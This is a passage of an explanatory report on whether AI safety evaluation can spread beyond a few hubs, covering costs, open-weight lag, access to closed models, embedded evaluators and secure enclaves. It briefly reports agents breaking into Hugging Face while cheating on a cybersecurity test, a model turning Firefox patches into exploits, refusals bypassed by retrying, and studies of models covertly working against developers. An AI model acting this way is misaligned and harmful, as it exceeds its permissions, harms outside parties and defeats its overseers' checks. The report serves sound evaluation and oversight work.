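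Brain drain is not inevitable, and Okolo and Raji also cite research that names Bangalore, Lagos and São Paulo among the emerging AI hubs. But having organisations in a city does not guarantee that specialists will move there. *Dorms for AI Safety*, whose writer lives in both London and Beijing, observes that China has several safety organisations but nobody seems to be flocking there as people do to Berkeley. It suggests that this may simply be because the organisations are new, and also mentions political and cultural constraints.

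A crowded hub also has an intellectual drawback, because people who share offices and friends may come to share mistakes. Specialists in the Bay Area and London already have somewhat different priorities, and the two groups can criticise each other. A third or fourth centre would add to this range of views only if its members formed their own, which is less likely if they all trained in Berkeley and depend on the same funder.

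### The debate over new hubs

One advocate of more hubs argues in detail for shared AI safety offices in cities such as Seattle, Austin and Montreal, which have many technical workers but no such office. These offices could house new organisations, independent researchers and people who work remotely for employers elsewhere, and could host events for people considering a career change. The advocate expects the main benefit to come from experienced people who would take a safety job in their own city but won't move for one. Remote workers might also get more done in company than at home, and more hubs would mean more variety of opinion.

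The same advocate raises four objections:

1. Starting a hub takes a lot of time from people who could be doing other valuable work.
2. A city needs a community to justify an office, but may need an office to build a community.
3. Offices are expensive, although money is not generally what AI safety lacks most.
4. The benefits of concentration may be so large that drawing people away from the Bay Area, London or Washington does more harm than good.

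*AI Safety Hub Free Agency* proposes a way around the first two. An experienced founder would spend three to six months in a city, set up the organisation with a local person who owns it from the start, and then advise remotely. One founder could start three or four hubs a year. The plan's author started a hub in Lisbon as an outsider and found that interested people were already there but had nowhere to go. A newcomer to Singapore also started a hub there with a local partner. Both examples are successes chosen by an advocate of the plan, so they can't show how often such attempts fail.

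The plan lists Seoul, Kyiv and Jakarta among its candidates. Jakarta's community exists only as a WhatsApp group. All of Africa has seven communities on the map of AI safety communities that the author used, fewer than the Netherlands. A sceptical reply to the plan argues that building a hub takes local knowledge and contacts, which a visiting founder lacks, and that existing organisations could give the same advice remotely. The Lisbon case is some evidence against this, though its founder relied on local people to make the hub work.

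The fourth objection is the most serious, but its force depends on where a new hub's members come from. If, in the model, 100 people who would never have moved to the existing hub join the 50 in the rival city, each of those 50 gains 11.0 and nobody in the existing hub loses. If the same 100 people came from the existing hub, the 700 who stayed there would each lose 1.3. A new hub that mainly serves people who can't move is therefore much easier to defend than one that competes for those who can. The organisers could find out which kind they have by asking members where they would otherwise work, although some members would guess wrong.

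It would also help to know how much specialists gain from living in a large hub. Researchers could study this by following the same people before and after a move, as Moretti tried to do with inventors. Provided they recorded the moves correctly and measured the work fairly, this would be better than comparing organisations in the Bay Area with similar ones in London, because there are few to compare and they differ in much besides location.

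A new hub could also train people well and then lose them. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* accepts that capable locals may leave for London or San Francisco, and expects others to replace them. One of its measures of success is that at least five people from each city get further fellowships or jobs in AI safety. A hub could meet that target even if all five moved to London. To learn whether the hub had made expertise less concentrated, its founders would have to count how many of the people it trained were still working in the city a few years later.

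## What can be copied cheaply: weights, tools and results

A laboratory can share weights, software and test results with others in many cities and still keep them, whereas a hub loses the specialists it trained when they move away. But even a cheap copy is useful only to a laboratory that can afford to run it and knows what to do with it.

### The price of a copy and the price of a test

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte per parameter, the file would be about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of one gigabit per second would transfer it in about 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. At a tenth of that speed, the download would take about 22 hours, which is still manageable.

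Running the model takes expensive hardware. For the model to answer at a useful speed, the whole terabyte has to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. If each has 141 gigabytes, seven hold 987, which is slightly too little, and eight hold 1,128. Using eight leaves 128 gigabytes for working memory, which the model needs to keep track of the text it is processing. Long agent runs need a lot of working memory, so eight accelerators is a minimum.

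Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the minimum to four accelerators, but this rounding, called quantisation, can change how the model behaves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who host a model themselves may unknowingly weaken it through quantisation, software bugs or wrongly formatted prompts. It advises them to try a few questions and compare the results with the developer's published scores before the real test.

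An evaluator can pay a provider per token instead of running the model on its own hardware. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the price of a full 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network attack. AISI generally made ten attempts per model.

| Model | Weights | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
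| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | $85 | $850 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | $460 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | $11.90 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its own bills may have been different.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model succeeds three times in ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either way would take about 80 attempts, which would cost $3,680 for GLM-5.2 and $6,800 for Opus 4.6.

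A laboratory that runs tests constantly might do better to rent accelerators. At an assumed price of $3 an hour each, eight would cost $17,280 for a 30-day month, the price of about 375 attempts with GLM-5.2 through a provider. Renting would save money only if the laboratory needed more attempts than that each month and the hardware could complete them within the month. Renting would also let the laboratory retrain the model or study its internal calculations, which providers don't usually allow.

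A good test costs much more to make than to run. In late 2026, AISI tested OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The network took five months to design, build and secure (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). If four people had worked on it full-time at $10,000 a month each, it would have cost $200,000, about 120 times as much as ten such runs. Twenty laboratories sharing a test like this could split that cost and pay $10,000 each.

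Laboratories that used the same test would also share its faults. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected services from a better starting position than AISI had intended, even though a security company had helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design. The more laboratories use a test, the more likely one of them is to notice such a mistake.

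### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models, which anyone can copy, are weaker than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 they had trailed by four months on average, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines the results of many tests into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI had earlier put the gap at three months and about 7 points.

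In the table behind the newer estimate, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scores 159.4. The confidence intervals are wide, from 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and from 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so the average lag is more reliable than a comparison of any two models.

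The gap in cybersecurity looks somewhat larger. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks to test on. It also made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' abilities, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

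Newer estimates differ, partly because they use other tests and models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. In December 2026 the figure was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon Ergo. An informal comparison of public and private benchmarks suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This estimate may be too pessimistic about open-weight models, because private testers often run them through outside providers, which may serve them badly.

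A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It judged that the model probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a later Chinese model.

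### What a trailing model can reveal

Open-weight models can themselves be dangerous, and nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 was given security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A laboratory anywhere could discover this kind of risk, and the discovery would matter to Firefox users no matter how far GLM-5.3 trailed the frontier.

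A new laboratory can also practise on an open-weight model, finding the bugs in a test and comparing its scores with published ones before it asks a company for access to anything secret. Once it has downloaded the weights, it can repeat the same test years later, whereas a provider can change or retire a closed model without warning.

A model that trails the frontier gives a rough lower limit on frontier capabilities, because the best closed models can probably do at least as much, but it gives no upper limit. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, whereas GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. They did it by forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. A laboratory whose best model was about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded only failures, and could not have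 predicted from them that a newer model would succeed every time, or how.

For the same reason, AISI declines to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Testing a trailing model also reveals little about how a particular closed model behaves. If GLM-5.2 never cheated in a test, GPT-5.6 Sol still might, because another company trained it with other methods. Similarly, AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again, but this doesn't show how well OpenAI's safeguards would hold.

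### Software and written instructions

The AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, its free testing framework, in May 2024. An evaluator supplies a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that sets how the model tackles them, and a scorer that grades the answers. The evaluator can then run the same test on another model with little new code. The components listed in AISI's *Inspect* include tools for the model, multi-turn conversations, grading by another model and a log viewer. An AISI toolkit adds sandboxes for testing agents.

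Evaluators can also copy complete tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a collection of several dozen, which AISI had put together with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. AISI says the collection now has more than 200 tests and that over 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own framework, because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. Both are strong endorsements from existing hubs. They show that Inspect saves experts time, but it is harder to tell how many new evaluators it has helped to establish elsewhere. AISI says that other governments have adopted Inspect, but does not name them.

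A testing framework also needs a good deal of engineering around it, which AISI says each team has usually had to work out from scratch. Its Engineering Playbook, released in 2026, describes this work in five layers:

- Evaluate covers the tests themselves.
- Isolate covers the sandboxes, with stricter containment for riskier work.
- Connect manages the link to model providers, so that an organisation can control its spending and keep a record of what its researchers do.
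- Run covers each researcher's machine, data and computing power.
- Scale explains how to host the largest open-weight models.

AISI intends the Playbook partly for organisations "building their own AISI". It links to code only where AISI has been able to release it, and a new institute would still have to find engineers and computers.

The Network's best-practice document on evaluation methods is dated 24 July and is for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The Network advises these evaluators to survey existing public tests, inspect individual questions where they can, avoid tests that are too easy or too hard to distinguish between models, and consider whether the questions may have leaked into training data.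 If another AI model does the grading, they should check a sample of its grades against human ones.

The most detailed instructions concern elicitation. The Network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of two to five questions, for getting to know the model
- a tuning set of 70–80%, for trying different prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, which evaluators use only for the final score

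Dividing the questions prevents the common mistake of reporting a prompt's score on the same questions used to choose it. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 25 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each. Chance alone makes each score vary by about 10 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 69% on average, so reporting it would overstate the model's ability by 19 points. Testing the winning prompt on new questions would give about 50% again. The percentages used to divide the questions are only a rule of thumb, and a laboratory with thousands of questions can tune on a smaller share.

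A newcomer could follow these instructions without visiting London. But they cover only automated tests with questions that somebody else has written, and exclude tests of agents, safeguards and behavioural tendencies. They also do not explain how to build a test or interpret the results. They therefore do not cover most of what METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, although the Network refers readers to other guides for agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network's members will give particular attention to agents next.

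The Network also leaves open which steps a laboratory with little money should prioritize. France's institute suggests that such a laboratory start by asking who will use the results and which findings would change their decision. It can then run light tests and follow up with more thorough ones only if the light tests find something.

### What a shared log lets others check

A score is the easiest thing to copy, but a distant reader can learn little from the score alone about how the evaluators got it. The Network recommends that evaluators keep full logs, meaning the transcripts and the grader's decisions. They should also record the model's version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code, and label trial runs so that nobody mistakes them for final ones.

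With these logs, an evaluator in Lima could look for refusals, software faults and cheating, check the grader's decisions, and regrade the answers under another rule. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol came from different ways of treating the same attempts, so someone with the logs could calculate a fourth. None of this requires access to the model or money for tokens.

A log can't show what the model would have done with a better prompt or a larger budget. An experienced reader may suspect poor elicitation but would have to run the model to confirm it. To help readers judge the elicitation, the Network asks evaluators to record the settings they rejected as well as the ones they used.

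Evaluation logs take far longer to read than to copy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, or about 55 million words at three-quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 3,600 hours to read them. Much of the total is probably the same text counted again each time the model reread it, but even a twentieth would take over four weeks of full-time work. AI systems can search the logs for cheating or refusals, provided that people check a sample of what they find.

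Some material should not circulate freely. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's AI safety institute wrote for a series by Network members, recommends giving different readers different levels of detail. The public should get enough to understand and assess the results. Trusted bodies, such as governments and members of the Network, may receive more sensitive material, and developers may need full details of any weaknesses. Evaluators who can't publish a dangerous dataset can still explain how they made and checked it, and perhaps include invented examples.

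The Canadian institute recommends withholding a large proportion of test questions to keep them out of training data. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the published and withheld questions. If it gets 90% on the published questions and 70% on equally difficult withheld ones, it was probably trained on the published ones.

This precaution makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the full test. A laboratory in Nairobi might be able to obtain the secret questions through Kenya's membership of the Network. One in Lima would have to find another way, since Peru is not a member.

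### Why copying is not the same as evaluating

A laboratory could have the weights, the software and the instructions and still produce poor or outdated results. Published research gives some reason to worry about this. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and identified 18,574 that tested language models, on tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. For each paper whose model had an ECI score, they calculated

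gap = score of the best public model at the time − score of the model in the paper

When a paper tested several models, the strongest was generally used. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was widening by about 4 points a year.

The comparison was with models that the public could already use, so secrecy can't explain the gap. The gap was also larger than the best open-weight models' 8-point lag in 2026, though the two figures cover different periods. Some of these researchers could probably have got closer to the frontier by using a free model.

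The gap is much smaller where the test date is known, with a median of 3.52 points across the 746 papers that state a date and evaluate a model with an ECI score. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full state when the tests took place, so they had to estimate most of the dates. An estimate that is too late makes a paper look more outdated than it was, because the tested model is compared with newer ones. Researchers who state the date may also choose their models more carefully, so the gap in the other papers could be larger.

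Many papers also omit details needed to interpret their scores. Among full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% say whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small shortcomings in a test could add up. If nine separate choices, such as the prompt or the tools, each preserved 90% of a model's performance, the measured performance would be only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of what the model could achieve. In practice the choices interact, and a good one can partly make up for a bad one, so this is not an estimate for any real paper.

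Gringras and Salahshoor did not test why researchers used weaker models, but they mention publication delays and lack of access as possible reasons. A doctor may also have tested a cheap model because it was the one a clinic could afford. Their audit compared fields and years, not places, so the results can't show whether researchers far from London and Berkeley fall further behind. Most of the audited papers are also very different from METR's work on dangerous abilities.

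Even so, the audit is good evidence that being able to buy access to frontier models isn't enough to keep researchers up to date with them. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that funders pay for access and that journals require a 13-item checklist of what was tested and how. Funding would help with long agent tests, which can cost hundreds of dollars per model. Stating the date, the model's version and whether its reasoning mode was on would cost almost nothing, and would let readers work out how far behind the frontier a result was.

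## Who may test closed models, and where

An evaluator whose work has fallen behind the frontier can pay to use a newer public model, but needs the developer's permission for any deeper access to a closed model. The third premise in the case for spreading evaluation, that anyone can copy models cheaply, therefore fails for the most capable models. Laboratories in more cities can test those models only with permission, and some kinds of permission are of little use outside the company's own offices.

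### Four levels of access

| Access | What a tester can find | Does it work from a distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What ordinary users can get the model to do, and how well its safeguards resist them | Yes, wherever the company sells it |
| Interface without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing makes it refuse | Yes |
| Pre-deployment access | Dangers that the developer can still fix before release | Yes |
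| Work on the premises | How the company trained the model, how its staff use it, and what its monitoring misses | Only in part |

A tester who has access only to the public interface can't always tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. The difference matters because an attacker may find a way around the safeguards. Testing a version without safeguards removes most of this doubt.

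Pre-deployment access means access to a model before its release, with or without safeguards in place. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested for deception, long autonomous work, laboratory planning and hacking. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. This favours groups that already have staff, computing power and finished tests, while a new laboratory in Lima would probably spend the two weeks getting ready.

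Some dangers arise before a company releases a model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a kind of assessment better suited to such dangers, because it covers a whole company and isn't tied to a release. Each participating developer gave METR its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. The developers then approved which non-public facts METR could publish. A company could share the same models and information with an evaluator on another continent if it trusted that evaluator.

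Evaluators working on site can also question staff and search internal records, but this takes time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which the researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Remote access to the same records for several months might have been more useful than the six days on site.

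### Why developers hold back

The first worry is that someone will steal the model's weights. A thief who copied the file could run the model anywhere and retrain it to drop its safeguards, and the developer could not get it back. This is a good reason not to send the weights to twenty laboratories, because the file would be only as safe as the least secure of them. Remote access would let those laboratories test the model while the weights stayed where they are, so the risk of theft is a poor reason to refuse it.

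The risk of misuse is a better argument against a remote connection. Anyone who broke into an evaluator's account could use an unrestricted model for the attacks the evaluator was studying. The developer therefore has to trust the evaluator's security as well as its honesty. METR (2026) has six levels of confidentiality for this reason. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. A new laboratory would have to set up something similar before a developer had much reason to trust it. Such rules also slow the spread of know-how, since evaluators may be unable to tell colleagues in the same office what they learned from a test.

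Companies also have trade secrets to protect. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with its researchers, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

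His argument has some force, since a safety report could spread the methods that cause the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and a reader can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to list the evidence it couldn't discuss. A second laboratory can see from that list what is missing, but it can't check how METR weighed that evidence.

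### The British dispute of 2026

Governments can restrict access too, as Britain's AISI found in the autumn of 2026. AISI had long tested the main developers' models before release. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that American bodies had tested the model beforehand but AISI had not. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the problem was so far limited to one Anthropic model.

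On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. According to Reuters' account of the report, the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

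A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American authorities had finished reviewing Astra before the British test began. The companies also had reason to take a request seriously, because the American government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, as Bloomberg notes.

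Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned 17 days after Politico's report. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, and the reported request had not mentioned Google, so the announcement does not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

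AISI has a large staff and budget, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. Its restored access still depends on voluntary agreements. A gap of 17 days is longer than the notice evaluators often get before a release, so it could cover the whole period in which a warning would be most useful. AISI can buy access to a model once it is on general sale, but it couldn't do this for Mythos 5.1.

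AISI's skill may still have helped it regain access. The American government and the companies benefit when a capable partner finds a weakness in a model before criminals do. A new institute in Kenya or Chile would have less to offer them, and its exclusion would probably attract less attention. If a country with close ties to the United States can lose access this easily, such an institute would be unwise to plan its work around closed models without a stronger guarantee of access.

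### A legal right to a model

The European Commission has such a guarantee, at least in law. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the European Union's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission may request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to test the model. If a developer doesn't provide access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

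The law would let an expert in Lisbon or Warsaw test a closed model through an interface without relying on the developer's goodwill. But the Act applies only to models that companies put on the European market. If a developer offers a model only in the United States, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1, the Commission probably can't demand access to it. The power is also meant for investigating particular concerns, and doesn't give European laboratories a regular place in testing before release. According to NPR, the Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it.

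The Commission also needs people who know what to ask for and how to test it. METR, which is based in Berkeley, says it gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. So even with a legal right to test models, Europe's regulator still gets some of its expertise from elsewhere.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have meanwhile begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident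 examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Unlike an AI company, however, a bank can't choose its examiners or decline to have any.

Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, was controversial. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models. Under a partnership that Anthropic (2025) had announced the previous December, the two formed a joint business group, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude.

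In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture might lose valuable work if it published a damaging report, and readers of a favourable report could not tell whether that risk had influenced it. There is no sign that Accenture has softened a finding, but the letter's rule seems reasonable because a conflict of interest reduces the value of even an honest report.

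The rule might also make it harder to spread evaluation across countries. The organisations best able to put evaluators in many countries may be large consultancies, which are also the most likely to have other business with AI companies. Accenture has offices around the world and can train large numbers of people, whereas METR listed only 31 staff in the 2025 count. Faculty belongs to the group of British firms that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe as having grown up around AISI.

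Anthropic gave METR much wider access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague in the same field, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. METR can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic may require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

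Infobae describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the top one as of mid-October, even though Anthropic had appointed Accenture first. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can also publish without permission. In the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise in assessing frontier models, including an understanding of how tests go wrong. This requirement is sensible, but it favours evaluators who have already had access, because people acquire much of that expertise by working with frontier models.

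OpenAI moved more slowly. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
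| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site from early December |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

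Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's conditions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, must approve each member of the team, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-level access.

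Apollo faces a different restriction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which allow it to publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the narrow scope of the work in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond those it has approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's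 pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, questions whether the assessments are independent at all.

The published terms clearly support Mowshowitz's complaint. It is too early to judge the larger complaint, because most of the work has hardly begun. Transluce's six weeks end in January 2027. It hopes to do a broader assessment afterward, but the two sides have not settled the details.

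### Whether embedding draws evaluators to the companies

The terms suggest that embedding will draw some evaluators to San Francisco, though none of these companies has said that they must move there. METR's team has office space at Anthropic, Transluce's will work at OpenAI on OpenAI's devices, and OpenAI's protocols include a section on a secure, on-site environment. Apollo is based in London, and if its six-person team came entirely from the 19 staff in the 2025 count, nearly a third of the organisation would spend four months inside OpenAI. Apollo has probably grown since then, and some of the team may work from an office in London, so the effect could be much smaller.

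Permanent moves from London to the Bay Area would make expertise look less concentrated by the earlier measure. If six of London's 69 evaluators in that count moved, the effective number of cities would rise from 1.7 to 1.9, because the two hubs would be closer in size. Nairobi and Lima would gain nothing and might fall further behind, since people inside the companies would learn things about the newest models that confidentiality agreements stop them from sharing.

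Embedding could also help spread skills if evaluators from elsewhere took turns on site and then went home, as the Glasgow physicists did after their week in Moscow. The visiting evaluators would need visas and the company's approval, and the American government has already shown that it may keep foreign nationals away from some models. The scheme would therefore work best for citizens of friendly countries.

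Much of what embedded evaluators examine is digital, including transcripts, code, training data and messages. They can also interview staff by video, though they would miss conversations in the corridor. Companies presumably want evaluators on site mainly because it lets the company control the devices and see who is using them. If technology let companies do this remotely, fewer evaluators would have to travel.

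### Testing at a distance on protected hardware

One candidate is the trusted execution environment, or secure enclave. This is a protected part of a computer that keeps programs and data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't normally read them. It could protect the developer's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's secret questions from the developer. A test would go roughly as follows:

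1. The two sides agree on a program that will run the test, and on what it may output.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed statement that identifies the exact code, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each side checks the statement. The developer then sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
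4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed output, such as a score.

The enclave can also calculate a hash of the weights, a short string of characters that would almost certainly differ if the file had changed at all. If the developer publishes the hash of the model it sells, anyone can check that the evaluator tested the same weights. The product may still behave differently from the tested model, because it also includes instructions and filters outside the weights.

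Evaluators of agents also need the transcripts, which the enclave could release at a limited rate. At 10 megabytes a day, a thief would need about 274 years to get out a one-terabyte model. But the transcript of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, at about four bytes a token, would be roughly 290 megabytes and take 29 days to release. At one gigabyte a day, the transcript would take about seven hours and the weights 1,000 days, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. The raw reasoning in the transcript could still reveal trade secrets.

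Trials have been much more modest. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has run a pilot with Anthropic and AISI, reportedly using GPT-2, a model from 2019. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has more than 600 times as many. Nvidia now sells accelerators with a protected mode, so larger models are possible in principle. However, a frontier model has to be split across many accelerators, and every link between them needs protection. An agent also needs tools and a sandbox, which must either run inside the protected system or connect to it safely. Nobody seems to have publicly reported a full agent evaluation of a frontier model done this way.

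Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, sometimes by tampering with the machine itself. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the hardware in its own data centre and letting the distant evaluator check the signed statements. The developer could then tamper with the machine to read the evaluator's secret questions, but replacing a leaked test is usually easier than recovering stolen weights.

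A developer could still refuse a test even if the enclave were perfect. Such an enclave would also have done little to help AISI in September, because the White House wanted American authorities to review the models first, regardless of how secure the British tests were.

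## Whether laboratories in different places get the same results

If ten laboratories in ten countries could all test the same closed model, their published scores would not all agree. Anyone combining the scores would need to know how much of the disagreement came from differences between the laboratories. On more complex tests, the laboratories could disagree more. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from tests of a model to tests of a whole system, and then of several agents together, adds many more sources of variance.

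### Repeatability and reproducibility

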